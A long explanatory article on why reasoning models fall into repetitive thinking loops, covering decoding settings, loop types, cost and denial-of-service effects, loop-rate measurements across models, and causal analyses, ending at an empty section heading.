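# Runaway and repetitive reasoning loops in AI models as a reliability and denial-of-service risk

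## How a reasoning model stops, and the ways it can fail to

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a chain of thought, or working in ordinary language, before it gives its answer. The working helps on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming, but it can get long. OpenAI tells developers to expect anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens (words or pieces of words) per request. Usually the model finishes its working and gives an answer, but sometimes it keeps repeating the same sentence, or restating one idea in different words, until something outside the model cuts it off. This is a reliability problem because no answer arrives. It is also a denial-of-service risk because the extra tokens take up computing time that other users need, whether the loop began by accident or someone sent an input designed to cause it.

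### One token at a time

A language model generates its reply one token at a time. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next, and software called the sampler picks one and adds it to the text. The vocabulary includes an end token, and the output stops when the sampler picks it.

Suppose a model has just finished a sentence of its reasoning, and only four tokens have any real chance of coming next. The numbers are invented and rounded.

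| Next token | Model's own probability | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p 0.9 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 1 |
| "So" | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0 |
| "But" | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0 |
| end token | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

The simplest sampler picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. Temperature (T) adjusts those weights before the draw. The sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales them all to sum to one. At T = 0.5 this means squaring them, which favours the most probable tokens, while a temperature above 1 flattens the differences. At temperature 0 the sampler always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Top-p sampling keeps only the most probable tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a set threshold, and samples from those. *The Curious Case of Neural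 Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method as "nucleus sampling" because the thousands of unlikely tokens, taken together, come up often enough to derail a text into nonsense.

If the same model faced the odds in the bottom row at the end of every sentence, its chance of still writing after 50 sentences would depend on how its tokens were sampled. With the model's own probabilities, the chance is 0.92 to the 50th power, or about 1.5%. At temperature 0.5, it is about 43%. Under top-p 0.9, it is 100%, because the first three tokens already add up to 0.92 and the end token is always excluded.

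### Why nothing inside the model guarantees an end

A model predicts when to stop just as it predicts any other token. It learned from its training text where outputs tend to end, and it can get this wrong just as it can get a date wrong. In *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) proved that common decoding methods can run forever. They constructed a small network that is certain to finish if the sampler uses the network's unmodified probabilities, but in which the end token always ranks last. Any method that discards the lowest-ranked token, such as greedy decoding or top-p sampling, therefore runs forever on this network.

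That proves only that a contrived network can behave this way, and it leaves open how often real models do. Welleck and colleagues then took the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, trained it further on Wikipedia articles, gave it ten-token openings and decoded greedily. Of the continuations, 37.91% had not ended by 500 tokens. Some of them might have ended later, but the lengths of the real articles did not cluster at 500 tokens.

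Developers can build stopping into the model itself. Welleck and colleagues tried a version of GPT-2 in which the probability of the end token can only rise from one step to the next, and every continuation then finished within the limit. However, the model became much worse at predicting real text, with perplexity rising from 20.92 to 27.25 (lower is better). An end probability that can only rise also seems poorly suited to reasoning models, which are meant to take longer over harder problems. A model that is guaranteed to stop can also still repeat itself first. Welleck and colleagues proposed a top-p sampler that always keeps the end token available, and they note that it can still produce repetitive text before it finishes.

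A model is less likely to stop once it enters a loop. Chen and Wang (2026) showed in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* that the model's probabilities always leave some chance of breaking out at each step, but that top-p sampling, at the usual thresholds above one half, removes this chance when the probability of the loop's next token alone reaches the threshold.

For these reasons, the guarantee that a model will stop comes from outside it, through the token limit, which is the largest number of tokens a request may produce before the server cuts it off. The context window, the most text a model can handle at once, also limits the length of a reply. A program can tell why a reply ended. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists separate values for a reply that ended naturally, one that reached the token limit and one that filled the context window. Other controls are less strict than they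 sound. Some older Claude models accept a budget for thinking, but Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes it as a target, with the token limit as the only hard limit.

Language models got stuck in loops long before reasoning models existed. Holtzman and colleagues had a larger version of GPT-2 continue 5,000 web texts for up to 200 tokens, and counted how often the result ended in a phrase repeated at least three times. This happened 73.66% of the time with greedy decoding and 0.36% with top-p sampling at 0.95, compared with 0.28% for human text. *Repetition In Repetition Out* (Li, Lan and colleagues, 2023) found a strong correlation between this behaviour and repetition in the training data. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025), looping became less severe as models grew and developers improved their instruction data (examples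 of requests with good answers). It returned with reasoning models, whose training text contains many examples of going back to an earlier point to recheck or revise it. In October 2026, Chen and Wang were still describing open-weight models that repeat a line until they reach the limit, inside reasoning, structured data and tool calls.

### Four failures that look alike on the bill

"The model wouldn't stop" can mean several different things, and a fix for one can be useless or harmful for another. The example here is an easy question: how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or 5? There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers are multiples of both, so the answer is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The traces below are invented.

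**A verbatim loop** repeats the same span of text word for word, often until the token limit.

> There are 33 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5. Let me check the overlap. Let me check the overlap. Let me check the overlap. Let me check

Ordinary software can spot this repetition by comparing strings. Cutting off the repeated output loses nothing, and a retry with different sampling settings has a fair chance of going better. The check still needs some care because correct output sometimes repeats too, as the digits 142857 do in the decimal expansion of 1/7.

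**A semantic loop** repeats the idea, or the failed step, in different words.

> 33 plus 20 is 53, but that counts some numbers twice. So 53 is too high. I should deal with the numbers on both lists. Adding the lists gives 53, which can't be right, because they overlap. Which numbers appear twice? The sum includes duplicates, so

String comparison finds little in this kind of loop, and a penalty on repeated words has little effect. Someone skimming the trace might even mistake the loop for careful work. Pipis and colleagues describe a case in which OpenThinker-3 1.5B, a small open model, had to count the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that make a number divisible by 22. It reduced the problem correctly, made a mistake when applying the test for divisibility by 11, reached a contradiction and started over. It then repeated the same mistake and reached the same contradiction several times,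 though each round contained real steps. To catch this, a monitor has to track the meaning of the text or the model's internal state. Trying a new approach is more likely to fix the problem than sampling again.

Semantic loops can turn into verbatim ones. On another contest problem, about pairing twelve letters into two-letter words, the same model first kept re-deriving the fact that each word is a sorted pair, then began repeating one statement about it without end. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same sequence more generally. Duan and colleagues grouped the sentences of looping outputs by the model's internal representation of each one. The text cycled through the same few groups, in varying words, well before any sentence repeated exactly. Ordinary reasoning also backtracks, but it then moves on to new ideas. A string-matching alarm therefore goes off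 late, after the useful part of the reasoning has ended. The finding does not show how likely circling is to become a verbatim loop, because Duan and colleagues worked backwards from loops that had already formed.

**Long reasoning that still makes progress** is the case that most needs protecting from crude fixes.

> The 6 multiples of 15 were counted twice, so the total is 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. I can check this by counting the other numbers. 53 are divisible by neither 3 nor 5, and 100 − 53 = 47. I can also count in blocks. Each run of 15 contains 7, so six runs give 42, and 91 to 100 add 5, which makes 47 again.

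For this question, the extra reasoning is overthinking, meaning the model reasons far longer than the task needs. It had the answer after two sentences. But each step still adds something, and on a hard problem a second check may catch a mistake. If such a chain hits the token limit, raising the limit is often sensible. Where the extra checks don't help enough to justify the added tokens, an operator can ask for less effort or use a model trained to be briefer. However, the stop reason is the same for a chain cut off two steps from its answer and for one that repeats "Let me check the overlap" ten thousand times, so an operator can't use it to tell them apart.

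A model working as an agent can fail to stop by **repeating an action**. An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, such as a search or a computer command, and reading the results. The ordinary software around the model is called the harness. In the most common pattern found by *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, the harness builds a prompt, calls the model, runs the tools the model calls, collects the results and repeats the cycle. In the sample code in Anthropic's documentation, the cycle continues for as long as the model's replies contain a tool call, with no counter, so the model also has to predict when to end the task. Developers can add external limits, and *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits, budgets and recursion limits among them.

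> Search orders for "4471": no results. Search orders for "4471": no results. Search orders for "4471": no results.

*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a looping action as a tool call that has the same arguments as an earlier call and returns the same observation. In one of the paper's runs, an agent that had to count clusters of online servers on a grid asked for the next unvisited server three times without marking it as visited, and got the same coordinates each time. The second and third calls were looping actions. A repeated call that returns something new doesn't count, so an agent can check on a job twice and find it running, then finished. But the definition does include some useful repeats. If an agent edits a program, reruns the tests and gets the same error message, the rerun counts as a looping action even though the agent has learned that the edit didn't work.

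Checks on a single reply won't catch this, because each reply in the trace is short, ends properly and stays well below its token limit. Only the harness has access to the whole sequence, so it has to compare calls and results and end the run if necessary.

### What a failed stop costs, and who pays

The most obvious harm is that the customer may get no answer, because a request can reach its token limit while the model is still reasoning. OpenAI warns that the customer then pays for the input and reasoning tokens without receiving any visible output. It advises developers who are starting out to leave room for at least 25,000 tokens. This is reasonable because a higher limit gives slow but productive reasoning more room to finish, but it also makes loops more expensive.

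Anthropic cautions that requests with more than about 32,000 tokens of thinking run long enough to hit system timeouts and limits on open connections, and recommends batch processing for them.

For the money, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, use a simple approximation:

cost of a request ≈ κ × (input tokens + reasoning tokens + answer tokens)

where κ is the cost of handling one token. At an invented price of $10 per million output tokens, a reply of 2,000 tokens costs two cents and a loop that runs to 32,000 costs 32 cents. Nobody would notice one of those. What matters is how many requests do it, and how many times an agent calls the model in one run. Chen and colleagues compared runs of one small agent with and without looping actions, and those with them took 10.5 more actions on average and produced about 11,000 more tokens. Not all of that is the price of looping,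 since a hard task can make an agent both loop and take longer.

Runaway replies also reduce the capacity left for other users. Liu and colleagues simulated a server where a tenth of the traffic was hostile and replies could run to 32,000 tokens. The hostile requests took 64.3% of the computing time and roughly halved the work the server could do for everyone else. A request that loops by accident occupies the hardware in the same way.

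Who pays for a runaway loop depends on the contract. Under per-token pricing, the customer does. OpenAI, for example, charges for hidden reasoning tokens as output. Someone who runs an open model on their own machines uses up hardware time and electricity. Under a flat subscription, the provider bears most of the cost, which can be large. TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) reports a test in which the research firm SemiAnalysis ran long coding and agent tasks on subscription plans until it hit the weekly limits. The $14,000 is what the tokens would have sold for at list prices, so OpenAI's actual cost is presumably lower. A loop also uses up part of the subscriber's weekly allowance.

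Flat pricing may not last for agents. In 2026 GitHub announced that Copilot, its coding assistant, would move to usage-based billing. Under the old plans, a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost the user the same, and GitHub had been absorbing much of the difference. Under the new plans, an agent that loops overnight uses up the subscriber's included credits first. After that, the subscriber can upgrade or pay for more, according to GitHub's *usage based billing for individuals*, which also points users to session limits that cap what an agent's task may spend.

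## Measuring how often a model loops

Two studies can report very different loop rates for the same model, so a loop rate means little without the settings used to measure it. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a small open model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the output of its much larger R1. Pipis and colleagues found loops in 49% of its answers to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. Duan and colleagues found loops in 6.67% of its answers to the 2025 problems from the same contest, equivalent to two problems out of 30. Both figures can be right because the studies ran the model differently and had different rules for what counts as a loop. Pipis and colleagues used greedy decoding. Duan and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 and added a mild repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already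 in the text.

### Setting up the runs

Measuring looping requires choosing prompts, sampling settings, a token limit, a number of samples and a detector, which is a rule for deciding whether an output contains a loop.

The prompts can matter as much as the settings. When Duan and colleagues ran the 7B model with the same settings on LoopBench, a set of tasks they built to provoke loops, its looping rate rose from 6.67% to 62%. Prompts like these are good for finding failures and comparing models. To estimate how many customers will get no answer, an operator should draw prompts from real traffic, even though most of those runs won't loop.

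Sampling settings should match those used in production, including any defaults the serving software applies. Greedy decoding makes loops common enough to study, but most developers of reasoning models recommend a higher temperature, so greedy loop rates probably overstate how often users see loops.

The token limit must be high enough for a loop to develop. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4, a family of open models from Google, and cut off most outputs at 1,536 tokens. That was enough to catch a model that quickly began repeating one phrase. With 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, the two larger models often failed in another way, correcting and re-correcting the same uncertain fact for thousands of tokens. A limit that is too low also cuts off healthy reasoning, which adds unfinished outputs unrelated to loops.

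If a model loops on 1% of requests, an evaluator who runs 100 requests has a 37% chance (0.99 to the 100th power) of seeing no loops. A common rule of thumb is that after n runs without a loop, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, so it takes about 300 such runs to be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%.

This arithmetic assumes independent runs, but repeated runs of one prompt aren't independent. In one test by Lazaridis and colleagues, the unmodified Gemma models looped in 46 of 384 runs, and all 46 came from four of the six prompts. Greedy decoding makes this worse because the samples are nearly identical. When Pipis and colleagues had a model continue the same text greedily five times, they got only two distinct continuations, which differed only because of small inconsistencies in the computation. With a fixed budget, adding prompts is usually better than adding samples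 per prompt.

### Deciding what counts as a loop

Published detectors differ a lot in how much repetition they require. Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if any span of 30 tokens appears in it at least 20 times. Liquid AI's July 2026 post *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* requires a section to repeat at least four times, over at least 60 characters.

Other detectors check only the end of the output, on the assumption that a model stuck in a loop will still be looping when it reaches the limit. In *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) take the last 64 characters, find their previous occurrence, and work backwards to see how far the pattern extends. They call it a loop if the repeated region covers at least 2,000 characters and three full cycles. Lazaridis and colleagues look for a unit of 5 to 40 tokens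 that repeats at least three times at the end.

Lazaridis and colleagues also needed a rule for lists. When they asked the smallest Gemma 4 model for the 88 constellations, it got most of the first 47 right and then gave "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88. Each line had a new number, so no stretch of text repeated exactly. Their rule strips the list numbers and counts a loop if four lines in a row have the same content.

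A loop can also be defined without reference to wording. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (Wolf, Wies and Shashua, 2026) defines it as repeatedly resuming from a step that the model has already found to be wrong. The paper is mostly theoretical and is about models that retry a problem within one chain of thought. Its definition covers semantic loops, which the text rules mostly miss. However, someone has to judge which steps the model rejected and whether it went back to them, and the paper gives no procedure for that.

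Here is another invented trace for the question about multiples of 3 or 5, where the correct answer is 47.

> 100 divided by 3 is a bit over 33, so there are 34 multiples of 3. But 3 × 34 is 102, so 34 is wrong. With 34 multiples of 3 and 20 multiples of 5, the total is 54. No, 34 was too many. So, 34 plus 20 is 54. Let me check the overlap. Let me check the overlap. The overlap is 6, so the answer is 54 − 6 = 48.

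The table applies each rule to this trace and shows how many copies of "Let me check the overlap." would trigger the rule, assuming that each word and full stop is one token.

| Rule | Verdict | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid AI: four repeats, 60 characters | Loop | 4 |
| Pipis and colleagues: 30 tokens, 20 times | No loop | 24 |
| Lazaridis and colleagues: three repeats at the end | No loop | 3, with nothing after them |
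| Twist and colleagues: 2,000 characters at the end | No loop | 77, with nothing after them |
| Wolf and colleagues: return to a rejected step | Loop | Irrelevant |

The figure of 24 comes from the sentence's length of six tokens. Five copies make one 30-token span, and each further copy adds one more occurrence of that span. Liquid AI's rule and the definition from Wolf and colleagues agree here, but the rule depends on the repeated sentence and the definition depends on the model's return to 34. Removing either part of the trace would change only one verdict.

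The choice of rule makes a similar difference on real outputs. Lazaridis and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 400 prompts from a collection meant to trigger loops. Liquid AI's rule flagged 181 of the outputs, and their own flagged 74. Since 95 outputs ended naturally, at least 124 reached the token limit without triggering the more sensitive rule. Some of those may have been repeating the same ideas in different words, and others may have just needed more tokens to finish.

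A looser rule catches more loops but also produces more false alarms. When Pipis and colleagues counted any 10-token span that appeared 10 times as a loop, the measured rate for OpenThinker3-1.5B rose from 30% to 84%. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged, and nearly all were false alarms, such as a solution that kept using the same algebraic expression. OpenThinker3-1.5B also had a lower measured rate than DeepSeek's 7B model under the strict rule but a higher one under the looser rule. Small changes to the strict rule did not change the models' ranking.

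The best way to check a detector is to compare its results with human judgement. Lazaridis and colleagues had people label 81 outputs without seeing the detector's results. About 88% of the outputs the detector flagged were real loops, and it found about 82% of the loops people had marked. Using a language model as the judge is cheaper, but its labels also need to be checked against human ones. *Speculative Probing* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to label whether reasoning traces looped without making progress. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini, given the same task with no training, scored 51.5 on a set where guessing would score about 50.

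### Loop rates on contest mathematics

The AIME study by Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. Each model answered every problem 20 times at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, giving 1,200 responses per temperature. The researchers limited each response to 30,000 tokens and used no repetition penalty. Every model looped under greedy decoding (temperature 0). In the model names below, "B" means billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

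| Model | Responses with a loop, greedy decoding |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Within a family, the larger models looped less. The two OpenThinker3 models were distilled from QwQ-32B, meaning that their developers trained them on its reasoning. The smaller one looped in 30% of its responses and QwQ-32B in 4%, so the smaller model can't simply have learned its looping from QwQ-32B. Looping decreased as the temperature rose and mostly disappeared at the higher settings.

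Harder problems caused more loops, except in Microsoft's two Phi-4 models, which looped more on easy ones. Pipis and colleagues took the five easiest and five hardest problems from each 15-problem exam paper, judging difficulty by how often the model got them right at temperature 0.8. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its greedy responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. The Phi-4 models often found the answer, began to present it, and then got stuck repeating sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text." They reached that stage more often on easy problems.

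The contest results seem to carry over to other subjects. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, smaller models again looped more than larger ones, and students looped more than their teacher. Chat models without reasoning training looped less than the reasoning models built on them, and some barely looped. The true gap is probably larger, because Pipis and colleagues used a looser rule to count loops in the chat models, whose answers are shorter.

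Wolf and colleagues also counted loops on the 2025 AIME, but only among responses that failed to reach the correct answer.

| Model | Failed responses with a loop, greedy | Failed responses with a loop, top-p |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 44% | 28% |

These percentages are shares of failed attempts, so they measure something different from the figures of Pipis and colleagues, although the numbers look close for the two models that both groups tested. If a model fails on half of its attempts and 48% of the failures contain a loop, only 24% of all attempts are failures with a loop. The figures suggest that, at least in small models, failed attempts often return to rejected steps even with ordinary sampling. They don't show that the loop caused the failure, since a model that has already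 gone wrong may be more likely to loop.

### LoopBench, a test built to provoke loops

Duan and colleagues built LoopBench from seven kinds of task on which they had noticed models looping. GPT-5 wrote the 700 tasks, 100 of each kind. Three kinds are arithmetic to many decimal places, such as square roots and long division. The other four involve tracking a long chain of states, as in the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks one at a time. The instructions require the model to write out every step.

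Two other benchmarks have very similar names. Loop-Bench comes from the LoopGuard paper. *LoopsBench* (2026) evaluates coding agents, and "loop" in its name means the agent's ordinary cycle of work.

LoopBench counts two types of loop. A numerical loop is a group of digits that repeats for more than 500 tokens. No task asks for more than 500 digits, so a correct repeating decimal isn't counted as a loop. A statement loop is a sentence or group of sentences that keeps repeating. The table gives results for some of the models. Duan and colleagues ran the open models at temperature 0.6 with a repetition penalty of 1.1. They used the provider's default settings for the hosted models, which users can reach only through the provider's servers.

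| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, hosted, thinking on | 18.6% | 4.9% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hosted, thinking on | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% |
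| Claude Opus 4.1, hosted, thinking on | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% |

The total combines numerical loops, which models produce with or without reasoning training, and statement loops, which are largely a problem of reasoning models. Nearly all of Claude's and Gemini's loops were numerical, and both models looped slightly less with thinking on. For an operator whose users never ask for hundreds of decimal places, the more relevant figure is the statement column, where the two models had about two loops in 700 tasks.

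Duan and colleagues found no significant link between a model's size and how much it loops, which seems to contradict the AIME study. The findings differ partly because size appears to reduce looping within some model families but is a poor guide for choosing between families. On LoopBench, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models loop less as they get larger, from 62% at 7B to 56% at 14B and 50% at 32B, while the Qwen3 models stay at about 30% from 8B to 32B.

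These rates are also far higher than the same models' rates on other hard questions. On the 2025 AIME and 200 graduate-level questions from another benchmark, no open model in the study looped more than 10% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never looped. So the 5% on LoopBench measures how the two models handle tasks chosen to make them fail.

### Newer models

The hosted models in LoopBench date from 2025, and Anthropic and Google have since released newer ones. Measurements exist for several open models from 2026. Before applying its training method, Liquid AI found loops in 22.9% of greedy responses from Qwen3.5-4B on a mix of reasoning-heavy prompts.

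Lazaridis and colleagues gave four Gemma 4 models eight requests for long factual lists, such as the episodes of a television series. They ran each request eight times with thinking on and eight times with it off, at temperature 0.7. Across the four models, 51 of the 512 outputs (about 10%) looped, but the rate varied widely. When asked to list the constellations with thinking off, the smallest model looped in seven of eight attempts. The largest model, with 31 billion parameters, looped in 13 of 64 outputs with thinking on and 1 of 64 with it off.

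Much of this is again due to the prompts. When the group added two new list requests, for the US states and the chemical elements, no model looped on either in 128 runs. The study shows that looping persists in 2026 open models and can be severe on a narrow kind of request, but it gives little idea of how often an ordinary Gemma user would encounter a loop.

### Reports from users of hosted models

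Users have also posted anecdotes about loops in newer hosted models. Nobody knows how many people ran the same models without trouble, and people whose requests worked have little reason to post. When a user gives a percentage, it applies only to that user's own requests, which may be unusual.

In *Infinite looping Thinking steps for Gemini 3 APIs*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user said that about 30% of their requests failed and that over half of their spending went to truncated responses. The requests had prompts of 5,000 tokens or more and required structured data in a strict format. The post includes a long sample of the model's thinking, with repeated statements that the format is valid. One passage of several sentences appears about ten times, mixed with reworded versions. Most readers would call that a loop, but the sample wouldn't meet the 20-occurrence rule from the AIME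 study.

In *Gemini 3 Flash Preview*, another post on the same forum, a user reported a failure rate of 3–5% when sending more than 100 prompts at once. The user was running a set of programming problems at temperature 0, and the model kept checking its solution against one number after another until it reached the limit. Someone replied that an attempt to reproduce the problem had failed, and asked for the exact prompt and settings. Two other users wrote that they had seen the problem too.

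The other reports give no rate. In *Model endless repeating the same statement*, a user of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, wrote that the model sometimes got stuck on all three hosting companies they used, which makes a fault at one host a less likely cause. In *"are" you chewing my tokens?*, a user of the coding tool Cursor saw Claude Opus 4.6 write the word "are" about 1,000 times while thinking. Someone replied that this was a known issue that had appeared earlier with other models, and suggested stopping the request and running it again.

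Together, the posts are good evidence that some newer hosted models still loop. They can't show which of these models loops most, or whether any loops more than its predecessor.

### Why accuracy scores hide looping

Benchmarks usually report the share of problems a model gets right. A response that loops until the token limit has no answer, so it counts as a failure, just like a wrong answer. Suppose two models each solve 60 of 100 problems. Model A gives 38 wrong answers and loops twice, while model B gives 10 wrong answers and loops 30 times. If a finished response takes 5,000 tokens and a loop runs to 32,000, model A uses about 554,000 tokens and model B about 1.3 million. The models also need different fixes, because model B might solve more problems if it stopped looping.

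Twist and colleagues measured how often responses that run out of tokens while still reasoning contain a loop. They ran seven small open models on programming benchmarks with greedy decoding and a limit of 32,000 tokens. On several combinations of model and benchmark, more than half of the responses reached the limit while still reasoning. Across all models and benchmarks, 94% of the responses that ran out this way contained a loop, although the share was only 62% for OLMo3-7B. By contrast, 99% of the responses that reasoned for more than 16,000 tokens and then answered had no detected loop.

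When a hosted model hides its reasoning, an evaluator may have only token counts and the stop reason to detect loops. At low temperatures, a response that hits a generous token limit while still reasoning has most likely looped. This inference is weaker at higher temperatures, where loops are rarer, and with lower limits, which cut off more reasoning that isn't looping.

Looping can also distort comparisons between settings. Liquid AI found that an early version of one of its models scored higher on benchmarks as the temperature went up and the loop rate came down. After Liquid AI trained most of the looping away, the model did worse at temperature 1 than at lower settings. Someone looking only at the earlier scores might mistake the drop in looping at higher temperatures for better reasoning.

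A grader may miss that a response failed to finish. A Phi-4 response that states the right answer and then repeats itself until the limit could pass if the grader only searches the text for the answer. In the Gemini 3 Flash report, the service labelled unfinished reasoning as ordinary output, so the user's software treated it as the final answer. Recording the stop reason for every response would catch both cases. Twist and colleagues also report the number of tokens generated per correct answer, which includes tokens from failed runs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged roughly 300,000 across their six benchmark settings.

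## Finding out why a model loops

Explaining a loop means finding out both why the model returns to text it has already written and why it then stays there. The causes can differ, and so can the fixes. An operator can watch for repetition and step in when a model rarely begins to repeat itself but almost never recovers, but stepping in may only delay the next return if the model keeps going back to the same failed step.

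Most of the evidence comes from small open models. To study causes, researchers need to read a model's probabilities and internal activations (the numbers it computes while producing each token) or retrain it, and outsiders usually can't do either with hosted models.

### Restarting from where the loop began

One way to separate the two questions is to cut a looping output where the loop starts and have different models continue it. Pipis and colleagues did this with OpenThinker3-1.5B's attempts at two contest problems, one about pairing letters and one about divisibility by 22. They gave the cut-off text to the same model (the student) and to QwQ-32B (the teacher, whose reasoning the student had learned from). They sampled 50 continuations from each and had GPT-5 count how many made progress, for example by correcting the original mistake.

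| Where they cut the text | Student, T = 0.7 | Teacher, T = 0.7 | Student, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter pairs, as the final loop begins | 1 | 34 | 8 | 32 |
| Divisibility, at the first contradiction | 19 | 50 | 21 | 48 |
| Divisibility, as the final loop begins | 10 | 34 | 27 | 42 |

From the first two cuts, the teacher usually made progress from the same text where the student had got stuck. It also avoided the loop in all five attempts with greedy decoding. The problem at those cuts was mostly in the student, which put too little probability on the step it needed.

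At the third cut, the teacher also got stuck in a loop in all five attempts with greedy decoding. By then the text contained several rounds of the same mistake and some repeated lines of arithmetic, and the text itself was apparently contributing to the looping. With sampling, the teacher still escaped more often than the student.

Anyone with a stronger model that can continue a partial chain of thought can run this test on their own model's loops. Two problems and one student are too few to show how common each pattern is.

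### A hard step beside an easy one

On the letter-pairing problem, the student model kept restating that each word is a sorted pair of letters, which was true and easy to write but didn't help solve the problem. Pipis and colleagues call this risk aversion and give a short proof showing how ordinary training can produce it.

Suppose that at a certain kind of decision, the training text takes a circular step (such as restating a fact) with probability p and the correct next step with probability 1 − p. The decision has n equally common versions, each with a different correct step, and the model can't tell them apart. By their Proposition 3.1, the best fit to the training text gives the circular step probability p and each of the n candidate steps probability (1 − p)/n.

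The proof is a small minimisation. Because the model can't tell the versions apart, it has to use the same probabilities in all of them. Call these q₀ for the circular step and q₁ to qₙ for the others. Training minimises the average loss:

−p log q₀ − ((1 − p)/n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

The probabilities must add up to 1. At the minimum, each one is proportional to the number multiplying its logarithm. Those numbers, p and n copies of (1 − p)/n, already add up to 1, so the probabilities equal them.

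With p = 0.3 and five indistinguishable next steps, each of the five has probability 0.7/5 = 0.14. The training text moves forward 70% of the time, but greedy decoding picks the circular step because, at 0.3, it is the most probable option. If the model faces the same decision again with the same probabilities, it picks the circular step again. With two next steps instead of five, each would have probability 0.35 and the model would move forward, though perhaps in the wrong direction. Greedy decoding goes in circles when the number of indistinguishable next steps, n, is greater than (1 − p)/p, which is about 2.3 here.

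The model in this proof has learned the correct probability for the circular step. It loops because it spreads the probability of moving forward across too many options. Many chat models loop less than reasoning models, and the proof suggests this is because their training text has fewer circular steps to fall back on.

To see whether a trained network behaves this way, Pipis and colleagues built a puzzle on a star-shaped graph. A start point leads to a hub. Five separate paths, each four steps long, lead out from the hub, and one of them ends at the goal. The network receives a list of the connections, with the points labelled at random, and has to write a walk from the start to the goal. In the training examples, the walk moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each point and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Every move is easy to learn except the choice of path at the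 hub, which requires working out which one leads to the goal.

They trained a network of about 85 million parameters on two million of these walks. A perfect learner would go straight to the goal under greedy decoding. The network often bounced between the start and the hub, and reached the goal in only 5.48% of puzzles, compared with 20% for guessing an exit once. Higher temperatures got it out of the hub, but accuracy rose only to about 20%, as expected if it picked exits at random.

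In a second version, the training walks sometimes took a wrong exit and came back, as a reasoning model might. At temperature 1, the network trained on these walks reached the goal 72.25% of the time, and its walks averaged 67.4 steps, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Randomness had broken up most of the looping, but the network still hadn't learned which exit to take.

When the paths were only two steps long, the same kind of network solved nearly every puzzle and rarely looped. This fits the finding that most reasoning models loop more on harder problems.

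The difficulty can also come from a network being too small. Pipis and colleagues trained three sizes of network on the short paths, using more labels to make the task harder. Under greedy decoding, the 12-layer network never returned from the hub to the start, while the 2-layer network did so about 10 times per puzzle and the 1-layer network about 53 times. The smaller networks also overestimated the probability of jumping back to the start, which should have been 0.3 at the hub. Their estimates averaged 0.47 for the 2-layer network and 0.75 for the 1-layer one. Those averages give extra weight to the walks that looped most. With every walk counted equally, they are 0.36 and 0.53. The proposition doesn't predict this overestimate, so small models may loop for a second reason. Pipis and colleagues suggest that networks favour simple, common patterns, but they didn't test this.

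These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. In the original experiments, the networks trained on padding (filler tokens that make sequences equally long) that the software should have hidden from them. Pipis and colleagues retrained the affected networks. Their main conclusions held, but some details changed, including how much the networks overestimate the jump back.

Three findings together would point to this cause in a real model: the loop restates something easy, the model loops mainly on hard problems, and a stronger model given the same text moves on. The match would still be loose, because nobody can list all the next steps available in a real chain of thought or say which of them the model can't tell apart.

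### Repeating the same wrong choice

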